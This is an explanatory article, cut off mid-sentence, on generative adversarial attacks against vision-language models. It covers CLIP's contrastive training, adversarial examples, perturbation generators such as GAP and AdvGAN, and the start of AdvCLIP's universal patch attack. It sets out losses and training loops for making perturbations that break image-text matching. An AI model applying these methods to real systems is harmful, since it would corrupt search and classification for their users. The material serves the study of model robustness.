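# Generative adversarial attacks on vision-language models: AdvCLIP and related methods

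## Background: image-text matching, adversarial examples and generative adversarial networks

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images and text together. Examples include search models such as CLIP, captioning models such as BLIP, and chatbots that accept images. Most depend on a measure of how well an image fits a piece of text. An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to the image, and sometimes to the text, to make this measure inaccurate. A photograph of a dog then no longer matches its caption, or it matches a caption for something else.

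An attacker can compute that change separately for each picture or train another neural network, called a perturbation generator, to produce it. *AdvCLIP* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains such a generator to produce a single patch that disrupts CLIP on many different images. *One Perturbation is Enough* (Fang, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduces C-PGC, a generator that changes a word of the caption as well as the image. Both attacks are designed to undo what the model learned in training.

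### How CLIP matches a picture with a caption

CLIP, a model from the company OpenAI, contains two encoders. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a vector, and that vector is the input's embedding. One encoder takes the image and the other takes the caption. A linear projection after each of them brings the two embeddings to the same length, so both land in one shared space and a program can compare them directly. CLIP compares them by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors $u$ and $v$:

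$$s(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The encoders learn to place a photograph of a dog near the words "a dog" through training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet and trained both encoders on batches of 32,768 pairs. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ pairings, of which only $N$ are correct, so each batch of this size contains more than a billion wrong ones. Training raises the similarity of the correct pairings and lowers that of the rest. The team first tried to make the model predict the words of each caption, but switched to matching because it was far more efficient. On one baseline, the switch alone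 made learning to recognise ImageNet categories about four times as efficient.

The quantity that training minimises is a contrastive loss known as InfoNCE. van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, introduced it for models that predict what comes next in data such as speech. With cosine similarity inside it, the form that *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also uses, the loss for one image is

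$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(u,v_0)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{i=0}^{K}\exp\big(s(u,v_i)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $u$ is the image's embedding, $v_0$ is the embedding of its true caption, and $v_1$ to $v_K$ are the embeddings of the wrong captions. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the formula separates close scores. The fraction is the probability the model assigns to the true caption when picking one caption from the set. CLIP computes this loss in both directions, from each image to all captions and from each caption to all images, and averages the two.

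An example with one image, three captions and a temperature of 0.1 shows how much an attack can change this number. Before the attack, the true caption has a similarity of 0.8, so its term in the formula is $e^{8}\approx 2981$, while the terms for the other two captions are $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ and $e^{1}\approx 2.7$.

| Caption | Similarity before | Probability before | Similarity after | Probability after |
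|---|---|---|---|---|
| True caption | 0.8 | 0.997 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| Wrong caption A | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.245 |
| Wrong caption B | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.3 | 0.665 |

The loss rises from about 0.003 to about 2.4. CLIP learns its own temperature, starting from 0.07 with a floor of 0.01. At that floor, the attacked caption's probability would be about two in a billion. But caption B comes first at any temperature, because temperature doesn't change the order of the captions, and a search engine uses only the order.

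The same embeddings can be used for classification. In zero-shot classification, the user writes a short text for each category, embeds the texts and assigns the image to the category whose text embedding is nearest, with no further training. Alternatively, the user can train a small classifier on the image embeddings. Retrieval and classification are both downstream tasks, which use an encoder that someone else has already trained. If an attack shifts an embedding, every downstream task that uses it receives a bad input.

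### Fusion layers in ALBEF and BLIP

CLIP encodes the image and the caption separately and compares them only in a final similarity score. This design suits search but makes it hard to answer finer questions, such as which of two people in a picture is wearing the hat.

*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced ALBEF, which keeps the separate encoders and adds a six-layer multimodal encoder on top of them. The added layers use cross-attention to update each word's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors for the parts of the image, with the most weight on the parts relevant to that word. A small classifier then takes the combined result and outputs the probability that the image and text match. The separate encoders train with the contrastive loss, while the multimodal encoder learns to fill in masked words with the help of the image and to tell matched pairs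 from mismatched ones. Training for the matching task favours hard negatives, which are wrong captions that resemble the right one.

*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) fuses image and text features inside the text encoder, using a cross-attention layer in each of the encoder's blocks. It adds a decoder that generates a caption one token at a time. Depending on which parts are active, the model encodes image and text separately, scores a pair jointly or captions an image. It is trained with a contrastive loss, a matching loss and a language-modelling loss for the captions.

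Later models often reuse an image encoder without retraining it. BLIP-2, the successor to BLIP, joins an image encoder and a language model that both stay frozen (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026) point out that a multimodal chatbot can inherit the weaknesses of its encoders, so a misleading image embedding passes into the stage that combines image and text.

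### Retrieval and its scores

Image-text retrieval has two directions. Image-to-text retrieval, also called text retrieval, ranks captions for a given image, while text-to-image retrieval, also called image retrieval, ranks images for a given caption. Papers on attacks report the two separately, and the same attack can produce quite different results in each.

CLIP ranks candidates by cosine similarity alone. ALBEF first ranks all candidates by the similarity of their separate embeddings, keeps a shortlist, and then reorders the shortlist by the matching score from its fusion layers. On Flickr30K, a standard set of captioned photographs, Li and colleagues found that reordering 128 candidates raised average recall from 97.3% to 98.6% for captions and from 91.0% to 94.0% for images, so the separate encoders already achieve most of the recall without reordering. An attack that pushes the true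 caption off the shortlist also defeats the fusion layers, because they score only shortlisted candidates.

The most common score is R@1 (recall at 1), the percentage of queries for which a correct item is ranked first. R@5 and R@10 are the percentages for which a correct item is among the top five or ten. In the ALBEF comparison on Flickr30K, CLIP reached an R@1 of 88.0% for retrieving captions and 68.7% for retrieving images. Retrieving captions is easier because each image in this dataset has several captions, and any of them counts as correct.

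Mean average precision accounts for the whole ranking and suits collections where many items are correct for one query, such as every caption of the same category. Suppose a model ranks five captions for an image, and two of them are correct. If the correct captions rank first and third, the precision is 1/1 at the first and 2/3 at the third, which averages to 0.83. If an attack pushes them down to fourth and fifth, the precisions are 1/4 and 2/5, which average to 0.325. Mean average precision is the mean of these averages over all queries.

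### Adversarial examples

The phenomenon is older than vision-language models. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change an image classifier's answer with a hardly perceptible change to the pixels, and they named the altered inputs adversarial examples. Given an image $x$ and a label $l$ of their choice, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ output that label:

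$$\min_r \lVert r\rVert_2\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m$$

In one demonstration, the classifier AlexNet correctly recognised a set of pictures, then labelled every one an ostrich after they were altered. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Random noise is much less effective. Noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, whereas the targeted network misclassified every adversarial version.

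Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial perturbations as small but intentionally worst-case changes to an input, and argued that neural networks are vulnerable to them mainly because the networks behave linearly. In a linear function, tiny shifts in many thousands of pixels add up to a large change in the output if they all push it the same way.

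The perturbation budget limits how large an adversarial change can be. Jain and colleagues write it in general form as $\lVert\delta_i\rVert_p\le\epsilon_i$, with a separate limit $\epsilon_i$ for the change $\delta_i$ to each type of input. The norm $p$ determines how the size of the change is measured. C-PGC limits the largest change to any pixel to 12/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, can move by at most 12 steps. For captions, it allows one replaced word. AdvCLIP limits the area of the change. Its adversarial patch, a visible perturbation confined to a small part of the image, covers 3% of the image, and the pixels inside it can take any value. These budgets limit different things and can't be converted into one another.

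Szegedy and colleagues computed a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is one fixed change meant to fool a model on most inputs. It is harder to find because it has to work on images the attacker has never seen, but applying it then takes almost no computation. Zhou and colleagues also favor a universal patch because an attacker could more easily use it in the physical world than a faint pattern spread across the whole image.

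An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any error, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model produces a particular output. Against a vision-language model, an untargeted attacker pushes an image's embedding away from that of its caption. A targeted attacker pulls it toward that of a chosen text, or tries to make a chatbot produce a chosen sentence. The three-caption case above is a success for an untargeted attacker but a failure for a targeted attacker who wanted wrong caption A, since B came first.

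Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters of the victim model (the model under attack) and can calculate directly how each pixel affects its output. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters and must either send the victim many queries and learn from the answers, or build the attack on a surrogate model, a stand-in that the attacker controls, and hope that the attack also works on the victim. The images and captions used to build the attack on a surrogate are called surrogate data, and they stand in for the victim's own data.

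Szegedy and colleagues altered images of digits until one network misclassified all of them, then tested other networks on the same images. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

Model transfer is success against a model with different parameters, while task transfer is success on a new task built on the same encoder. Papers call both "transferability", so they are easy to confuse. AdvCLIP's main claim concerns task transfer. Zhou and colleagues assume an attacker who has downloaded the same encoder the victim uses but knows neither the task built on it nor the data, a setting they call quasi-black-box. An attack made under those conditions is downstream-agnostic. The attacker still has full access to the encoder, so a good result is weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a different one. C-PGC's black-box tests measure model transfer, which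 is the harder problem. Fang and colleagues train the generator on one model and try its output on others.

The attacker can also choose which parts of the image-text pair to change. AdvCLIP perturbs only the image, while C-PGC changes both the image and the caption. This choice affects who could carry out the attack, because someone who uploads a picture controls its pixels but not the search phrases other users type.

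### Two definitions of attack success rate

Papers in this field usually report an attack success rate, and the term does not have a fixed meaning.

For retrieval, Zhou and colleagues measure an attack's success by the drop in mean average precision, which is the score on clean images minus the score on attacked ones. For classification, they use the drop in accuracy and the fooling rate, which is the share of all test images that the model misclassifies under attack. Taken literally, the fooling rate includes images that the model already got wrong without an attack, so it exceeds the drop in accuracy by exactly the clean error rate.

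Fang and colleagues report the share of the model's correct matches that become wrong after the attack. Their main results use R@1, so a match counts as correct only if the right item ranks first.

The two calculations give different results even on the same outcomes. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly, and under attack 40 of those 80 remain correct while the 20 wrong answers stay wrong. The model loses 50% of its correct answers, but its accuracy drops by 40 percentage points. The choice of retrieval score widens the gap. If the only correct caption slips from first place to second, this counts as a complete success under C-PGC's measure, while the average precision for that query falls only from 1 to 0.5. If the caption slips from third place to fiftieth, this doesn't count under C-PGC's measure because the pair was already wrong at R@1, but the average precision falls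 from 0.33 to 0.02.

The two figures also have different maximums. AdvCLIP's cannot exceed the model's clean score, so on a dataset where clean mean average precision is 70%, even a perfect attack scores at most 70. C-PGC's can reach 100% on any dataset. AdvCLIP's figure can also be negative if a perturbation improves the ranking, as happened with some of the older attacks that Zhou and colleagues tested. The two papers' figures cannot be compared, so a higher percentage in one is not evidence of a stronger attack.

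### Generative adversarial networks

The remaining ingredient comes from image synthesis. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proposed training two networks against each other. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial sample, such as a picture. A discriminator $D$ receives either a real sample or an artificial one and outputs the probability that it is real. The authors compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The two networks play for a single quantity, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator to lower:

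$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator classifies real samples as real, and the second when it classifies artificial ones as artificial. Training alternates between one or more discriminator steps, with the generator held fixed, and one generator step. The generator step uses the discriminator's output to determine which changes would have made the generated sample more likely to be classified as real.

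For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of the real data and the generator's samples. An image three times as likely among the real data as among the generated samples gets 0.75. When the two distributions coincide, the output is 1/2 everywhere and the discriminator does no better than chance. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the game's only optimum is where the distributions coincide, provided the networks can represent any function. Real networks can't represent every function, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical conditions for convergence do not hold for them. Practitioners instead rely on heuristics that tend to work.

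The original paper proposed one of those tricks, which is to train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead of minimising $\log(1-D(G(z)))$. Early in training, the generated samples are poor and the discriminator rejects them with confidence, so $\log(1-D(G(z)))$ is nearly flat and gives the generator little to learn from. If the discriminator gives a fake a 1% chance of being real, the slope of $\log D(G(z))$ is about a hundred times as steep.

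Another known failure is collapse, in which the generator turns many different noise inputs into the same output. This defeats the purpose of a network meant to produce varied pictures. It does not matter for a universal perturbation, because the attacker wants a single output, and both AdvCLIP and C-PGC feed their generators one fixed noise input.

The word "adversarial" has two meanings here. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a victim model, whereas a generative adversarial network trains a generator against its own discriminator and need not involve an attack. AdvCLIP combines the two. It trains its generator using CLIP's encoders to measure how far the patch has moved the embeddings, and a discriminator to keep the altered image natural-looking. C-PGC has no discriminator and controls visibility through the perturbation budget alone.

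## How a network is trained to generate perturbations

AdvCLIP and C-PGC both build on a training procedure that several research groups developed in 2017 to attack image classifiers. The attacker needs a surrogate model with known parameters, which stay frozen while the attacker trains the perturbation generator and, if the attack has one, a discriminator.

### The training loop

One training step goes as follows:

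1. Random noise, or a training image, goes into the generator.
2. The generator outputs a perturbation of the same size as the image.
3. A fixed rule shrinks the perturbation until it fits the perturbation budget.
4. The program adds the perturbation to the training images and clips any pixel value that has left the valid range.
5. The frozen surrogate processes the altered images, and a loss function turns its output into a single number, which is low when the attack works.
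6. The program calculates how each of the generator's weights affects that number and adjusts the weights to lower it.

After many thousands of steps, the attacker keeps the generator and no longer needs the surrogate.

Step 6 relies on the chain rule. Let $\theta$ be the generator's weights, $\delta$ the perturbation after step 3 and $x'=x+\delta$ the altered image. Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial x'}{\partial \delta}\cdot\frac{\partial \delta}{\partial\theta}$$

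The factor $\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial x'$ measures how much each pixel of the altered image affects the surrogate's loss. Computing it requires backpropagating through the surrogate, so the attacker needs the surrogate's parameters. The factor $\partial\delta/\partial\theta$ converts these pixel gradients into changes to the generator's weights. All training images share those weights, so training averages the changes across images, which cancels any change that strengthens the attack on one image but weakens it on fifty others.

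A generator can fit a perturbation to an image it receives as input. If it receives only noise, it has no information about the image, so it has to produce a universal perturbation, one that works on most images.

The rule in step 3 has to let gradients through so that the generator can be trained. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (GAP; Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the output $\delta$ by $\min(1,\epsilon/\lVert\delta\rVert_p)$, where $\epsilon$ is the budget. If the budget is 10 steps per pixel and the generator's largest change is 40, every change shrinks to a quarter of its size, but if the largest change is 6, the output stays the same. *NAG* (Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) instead passes the output through a function that squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1, then multiplies by the budget.

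### Costs in training and in use

The older approach optimises each image separately. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy takes one step:

$$x'=x+\epsilon\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the classifier's loss for the correct label $y$, which the attacker wants to raise. Each pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. Iterative versions take many smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, uses 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Every step requires a forward and a backward pass through the surrogate, and the attack has to start over for each new image.

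A generator moves nearly all of this computation into training. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) trained its generator for 150 passes over 40,000 ImageNet pictures, so the target model processed about six million altered images. The same amount of processing would be enough to attack 600,000 images separately at 10 steps each, or 20,000 images at 300 steps. By this rough count, which leaves out the computation needed to run the generator itself, an attacker with a few hundred pictures has no reason to train a generator for speed alone. Training can take much less computation, though, as Mopuri and colleagues used 10,000 images and found that progress levelled off after 60 to 70 passes.

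Once trained, the generator is very fast. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, introduced a generator called AdvGAN and timed the production of 1,000 adversarial images. AdvGAN took less than 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the one-step gradient method and more than three hours for full optimisation. These times exclude AdvGAN's training. Only the saving over full optimisation matters much in practice. Poursaeed and colleagues report 0.28 milliseconds per image for a targeted attack on the classifier Inception-v3, compared with the several minutes per image they cite for a strong optimisation method. A universal perturbation takes even less computation, because the attacker runs the generator only once.

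Once the generator is trained, the attacker also no longer needs access to the model's parameters, which a gradient attack needs for every new image. Xiao and colleagues call this setting semi-whitebox.

A generator's perturbations fit each image less closely than perturbations optimized for that image alone. *NAT* (2025) reports that generators often produce the same pattern whatever the input image. To address this, it trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron of the embedding. An attacker with several such generators can then find one that works on the victim model in fewer than ten queries.

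### From noise to a universal perturbation

Universal perturbations already existed when Hayes and Danezis began. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had built them by going through a set of images one at a time and adding a small correction whenever the current perturbation failed. Hayes and Danezis replaced this procedure with a generator that turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation. Their generator has no discriminator. Its untargeted loss is

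$$\mathcal{L}=\max\Big\{\log f(x')_{c}-\max_{i\neq c}\log f(x')_i,\;-\kappa\Big\}+\alpha\lVert\delta\rVert_p$$

where $f(x')_i$ is the probability the classifier gives to class $i$, and $c$ is the class it chose before the attack. The part in braces compares the original class with its strongest rival. If the classifier gives the original class 0.9 and the rival 0.05, the difference is $\log 18\approx 2.9$. If the perturbation changes these to 0.3 and 0.5, the difference is negative. Hayes and Danezis set $\kappa$ to 0, so at that point the braces contribute nothing more and only the last term, which penalises the size of the perturbation, still matters. The generator therefore puts its effort into images that still resist. They also began with a tenth of the budget and raised it whenever the loss stopped falling.

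They measured the error rate on altered images and wrote that their generator consistently outperformed earlier methods. Their results support this for one of the two limits they set on the perturbation. When each pixel could change by at most 10 steps, the generator beat the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on held-out images for all six pairs of model and dataset. The margins on ImageNet were small, at 84.6% against 82.3% for the classifier VGG-19 and 88.1% against 87.9% for ResNet-152. When they limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead, the older method did better in four of the six cases.

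Two side experiments by Hayes and Danezis matter for attacks on vision-language models. In the first, they trained one generator on fresh noise at every step and another on a single fixed noise vector, and the error rates differed by no more than a percentage point. AdvCLIP and C-PGC therefore probably lose little by using fixed noise. In the second, they trained on less data from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. With 50 training images, the perturbation fooled ResNet-101 on 17.1% of held-out images. With a fifth of the training set, this rose to 80.2%, close to the 85.1% they reached with the full set.

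Poursaeed and colleagues designed GAP to cover more cases with one architecture. The generator is a network of the kind used to translate one image into another, such as a photograph into a painting. It takes a fixed noise pattern for a universal perturbation or the picture itself for an image-dependent one. If $H$ is the cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from a given label, the losses are

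$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{untargeted}}=-\log H\big(f(x'),y\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{targeted}}=\log H\big(f(x'),t\big)$$

with $y$ the true label and $t$ the attacker's chosen one. There is no penalty on size, because the scaling rule already enforces the budget.

GAP's main measure is the fooling rate, here the share of images whose predicted label changes. When each pixel value could change by at most 10 levels, its universal perturbations reached 83.7% on VGG-16 and 80.1% on VGG-19, compared with 78.8% and 77.8% for the method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. On ResNet-152, with a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, GAP reached only 79.5%, compared with 88.5% for their method.

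Giving the generator the image had mixed effects. On VGG-16, image-dependent perturbations fooled the classifier slightly less often than the universal one (80.8% against 83.7%). A generator that receives the image could in principle ignore it and output the universal perturbation, so training evidently failed to find that better solution. In targeted attacks, the image helped considerably. Across ten randomly chosen target classes, Inception-v3 assigned the attacker's label to 52.0% of images under a universal perturbation and 89.1% under image-dependent ones. The universal perturbations visibly resembled their targets, and one made the classifier label 74.1% of all images as a soccer ball.

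GAP later became a baseline for attacks on vision-language models, and it has no discriminator either, despite its name.

### What a discriminator adds

Mopuri and colleagues replace the discriminator of a generative adversarial network with the frozen target classifier. Because the classifier never adapts, training is an ordinary minimisation rather than a contest between two learning networks. NAG, GAP and the generator of Hayes and Danezis are not, strictly speaking, generative adversarial networks, and neither are C-PGC and many other later attacks that papers call "generative".

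The frozen classifier also can't prevent collapse. Mopuri and colleagues wanted a varied supply of universal perturbations, so they added a term that rewards the generator when two of its perturbations, applied to the same image, lead to different outputs from the classifier. The perturbations still fooled classifiers more often than those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with an average fooling rate of 65.7% against 57.7% across the model pairs tested, including transfers to other classifiers.

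AdvGAN does have a discriminator. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), identifies it as the difference between AdvGAN and an earlier perturbation-generating network called P-ATN. AdvGAN's generator $G$ takes an image and outputs a perturbation for it. The discriminator $D$ then receives either the altered image or an unaltered one and learns to tell them apart. Xiao and colleagues combine three terms:

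$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f\big(x+G(x),t\big)}_{\text{fool the classifier}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D(x)+\log\big(1-D(x+G(x))\big)\big]}_{\text{look real}}+\beta\,\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\max\big(0,\lVert G(x)\rVert_2-c\big)}_{\text{stay small}}$$

Training adjusts the generator to lower the total loss and the discriminator to raise it. The loss $\ell_f$ is low when the classifier outputs the target label $t$, and the last term is zero unless the perturbation is longer than $c$.

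A discriminator is used because a budget limits the size of a change but not its appearance. Faint grain and a regular checkerboard can have the same largest pixel change, yet people notice the checkerboard sooner. A discriminator can learn to detect such regular patterns, and its gradient then steers the generator away from them. But the attacker has to train a second network and find a weight $\alpha$ that balances realism and attack strength.

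There is little evidence that the discriminator works as intended. On handwritten digits, AdvGAN's attack succeeded 98.3% of the time with the discriminator's loss term and 91.1% without it. This is surprising because an extra requirement would normally weaken an attack. Xiao and colleagues did not repeat the comparison on photographs. They did show people pairs of original and altered photographs and ask which looked more realistic. People chose the altered one 49.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the study did not test images made without a discriminator, and the pixel changes were at most 0.01, so people might have missed them anyway. Poursaeed and colleagues tried adding a discriminator's loss to GAP and report only that it "led to sub-optimal results".

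The argument for using a discriminator is stronger when the perturbation budget does little to hide the change, as with AdvCLIP's patch, whose pixels may take any value.

AdvGAN also introduced a way to attack a model that the attacker can only query. The attacker trains a local copy to imitate the victim's outputs, then trains the generator against the copy. A copy trained only on ordinary images imitates the victim poorly on altered ones, and against a ResNet classifier on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded 10.3% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues instead alternated between training the two networks, sending the generator's latest images to the victim and retraining the copy on the victim's outputs, the success rate rose to 78.5%.

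### CLIP enters the loss

The losses described so far are computed from a classifier's class probabilities. Encoders like those in CLIP output only embeddings, so an attack on them needs a loss that works on embeddings.

Later generators against image classifiers had already moved in this direction. They push the altered image's internal features, the numbers the surrogate's middle layers compute, away from those of the clean image. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) does this with networks trained on unlabeled images. This kind of attack needs no list of classes and can use any encoder.

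In *GAMA*, Aich, Ta and colleagues (2022) used CLIP to help train a generator to attack classifiers that list several objects in a scene. CLIP's text embeddings helped them choose where to push the image features. They wrote texts for pairs of objects that occur together in the training data, such as "a photo depicts cat and dog", and embedded them with CLIP. During training, they compared each clean image with a random sample of these texts and selected the least similar one. For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, this might be the text about a car and a bicycle.

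Let $z$ and $\hat z$ be the surrogate classifier's features for the clean and the altered image, $\rho_{\text{txt}}$ CLIP's embedding of the selected text and $\rho_{\text{img}}$ its embedding of the clean image. All have $K=512$ numbers. The two losses that involve CLIP are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{txt}}=\tfrac{1}{K}\Big(\lVert\hat z-\rho_{\text{txt}}\rVert_2^2+\max\big(0,\;\alpha-\lVert\hat z-z\rVert_2\big)\Big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}=-\tfrac{1}{K}\lVert\hat z-\rho_{\text{img}}\rVert_2^2$$

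Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{txt}}$ pulls the altered image's features toward the unsuitable text and keeps them at least a margin $\alpha$ from the clean image's features. Minimising $\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}}$ pushes the altered image's features away from CLIP's embedding of the clean image. A third term lowers the cosine similarity between $\hat z$ and $z$.

GAMA uses CLIP to guide training but does not attack it. The altered image passes only through the surrogate classifier, while CLIP embeds the clean image and the texts to provide reference points for the training loss. The surrogate and CLIP learned their features separately, so their vectors have the same length but may not have the same meaning. It is therefore unclear why surrogate features close to a text's CLIP embedding should represent what the text describes. Aich and colleagues found that each CLIP term made the attack stronger,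 but they did not test whether replacing the text embedding with a random vector would have done the same.

The victim models were image classifiers and object detectors. With VGG-19 as the surrogate and the multi-object dataset PASCAL-VOC as training data, GAMA reduced the average accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers from 73.8% to 19.6%, compared with 35.8% for the best earlier generator. With the dataset MS-COCO and the same surrogate, the earlier method TAP reduced average accuracy to 17.1%, and GAMA to 19.8%. Aich and colleagues report these figures but state that GAMA beat its closest rival in all cases on these classifiers.

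Ye, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual-modality Adversarial Attack with Semantic Perturbation*, made CLIP itself the surrogate, so the altered image now goes through CLIP's image encoder. The generator takes an image, and its loss is the sum of

$$\ell_{\text{feat}}=-\lVert F-F'\rVert^2,\qquad \ell_{\text{tri}}=\lVert F'-T_{\text{far}}\rVert^2+\max\big(0,\;\alpha-\lVert F'-T_{\text{true}}\rVert^2\big),\qquad \ell_{\text{cls}}=\frac{1}{0.1+H}$$

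$F$ and $F'$ are CLIP's embeddings of the clean and altered images. $T_{\text{true}}$ is the embedding of the text for the correct label, and $T_{\text{far}}$ is the embedding of the text for the label least similar to the clean image. All the embeddings have length 1, so $\lVert F-F'\rVert^2$ equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity of $F$ and $F'$. $\ell_{\text{feat}}$ therefore directly lowers the score CLIP uses for matching. $H$ is the cross-entropy of CLIP's prediction against the correct label, and the last term falls from 10 toward 0 as $H$ increases.

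After training the generator for a while, Ye and colleagues freeze it and revise the text template that holds each label, such as "A clean photo of" followed by the name. Their program masks one word of the template at a time to find which words contribute most to the wrong answer. It then replaces those words with suggestions from the language model GPT-2, choosing the ones that best restore the correct match. They then train the generator against the new template and repeat the process for ten rounds, which take about eight hours on one graphics card. As in a generative adversarial network, the generator faces an opponent that adapts, but here the opponent restores the match between image and text instead of judging whether an image looks real.

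The alternation made little difference against CLIP and a large one against another model. On ImageNet it left the accuracies at these levels:

| Training method | CLIP | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.0% | 76.5% |
| Generator only, fixed template | 9.7% | 54.3% |
| Random new templates | 9.1% | 39.7% |
| Alternating generator and template updates | 7.8% | 25.3% |

Random templates gave half of the improvement on ResNet-50, so part of the benefit comes simply from training against varied wording. On CIFAR-10, only the optimised templates helped.

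Ye and colleagues tested eight image classifiers and CLIP, which served as a zero-shot classifier. Averaged over groups of similar architectures, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.0% to 23.3%. They also retrained the older generator of Hayes and Danezis with CLIP as its surrogate, and it lowered accuracy to 31.8%, so much of the damage does not depend on the newer losses or the alternation. These tests covered only classification, so they do not directly measure damage to retrieval or captioning.

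### Generators in the 2026 benchmark

Papers on generators usually compare their method with a few others, and each paper chooses its own settings. Wang and colleagues tested attacks on image classifiers under the same settings, using 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures, a limit of 16 steps per pixel and thirteen victim models. Four victims are convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small sliding filters. Four are vision transformers, which split it into patches and relate the patches to one another, and the remaining five have a defence. Attack success rate here means the share of altered images that the victim misclassifies.

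| Untargeted attack in the generation-based category | VGG-16 | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) | Average of 13 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.8% | 53.5% | 94.1% | 75.1% |
| CDTP | 99.2% | 38.3% | 68.7% | 69.6% |
| DSVA | 90.3% | 56.3% | 53.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | 90.1% | 18.1% | 27.0% | 52.2% |
| DiffAttack | 51.3% | 30.7% | 47.1% | 48.2% |
| ADA | 89.4% | 18.1% | 39.5% | 44.1% |
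| FAP | 68.4% | 16.0% | 32.6% | 42.9% |

The choice of training loss makes a large difference to an attack's strength. LTP, the strongest attack, trains its generator to push apart a classifier's internal features for the clean and altered images. Aich and colleagues call this method TAP, and it beat GAMA in the exception above. DSVA, which uses features learned without labels, is ahead of LTP on ViT but well behind it overall. Almost all of these attacks are weaker on transformers than on VGG-16, which matters for attacks on vision-language models because many versions of CLIP use a transformer as the image encoder.

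Simple gradient attacks do worse than the best generators. The basic iterative method has an average success rate of 27.7%, or 38.3% with momentum, which carries part of each step's direction into the next. But more elaborate per-image attacks now outperform the generators. One of them, OPS, combines transformations with random perturbations of the adversarial examples and averages 91.2%. Wang and colleagues warn against direct comparisons between categories, because attackers can combine methods from several of them. They add that many recent attacks are stronger because they calculate many more gradients, and they ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use. Success rates also don't reflect a generator's main advantage, which is its speed after training.

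Targeted attacks are much harder. M3D, the best of the three targeted generators, trains against two surrogate classifiers and reduces the disagreement between them, so that the perturbation depends less on features specific to either one. Its success rate averages 46.8%, compared with 29.9% and 23.2% for the other two. Against a classifier trained on adversarial examples, none of the three exceeded 0.2%.

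## How AdvCLIP trains its adversarial patch

AdvCLIP uses the training loop described above, with CLIP as the frozen surrogate and a single patch as the generator's output. The attacker doesn't know what the victim will use CLIP's embeddings for, so the patch has to damage those embeddings in a way that carries over to any use.

### What the attacker has

Zhou and colleagues assume that the victim has downloaded a public version of CLIP and trained a small network on top of it, called a head, that turns embeddings into search results or class labels. The attacker has the same version of CLIP but has never seen its training data or the victim's head or data. The attack is untargeted and changes only images, not captions or search phrases.

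AdvCLIP also assumes that the victim leaves CLIP's parameters unchanged, because retraining CLIP would remove the benefit of downloading it. This assumption favours the attacker because the victim's encoder is then identical to the one used to train the patch, and only the head is new.

For a retrieval head $c$, an image $x$ with caption $t$, and CLIP's image and text encoders $E_v$ and $E_t$, the attacker wants a change $\delta$ such that

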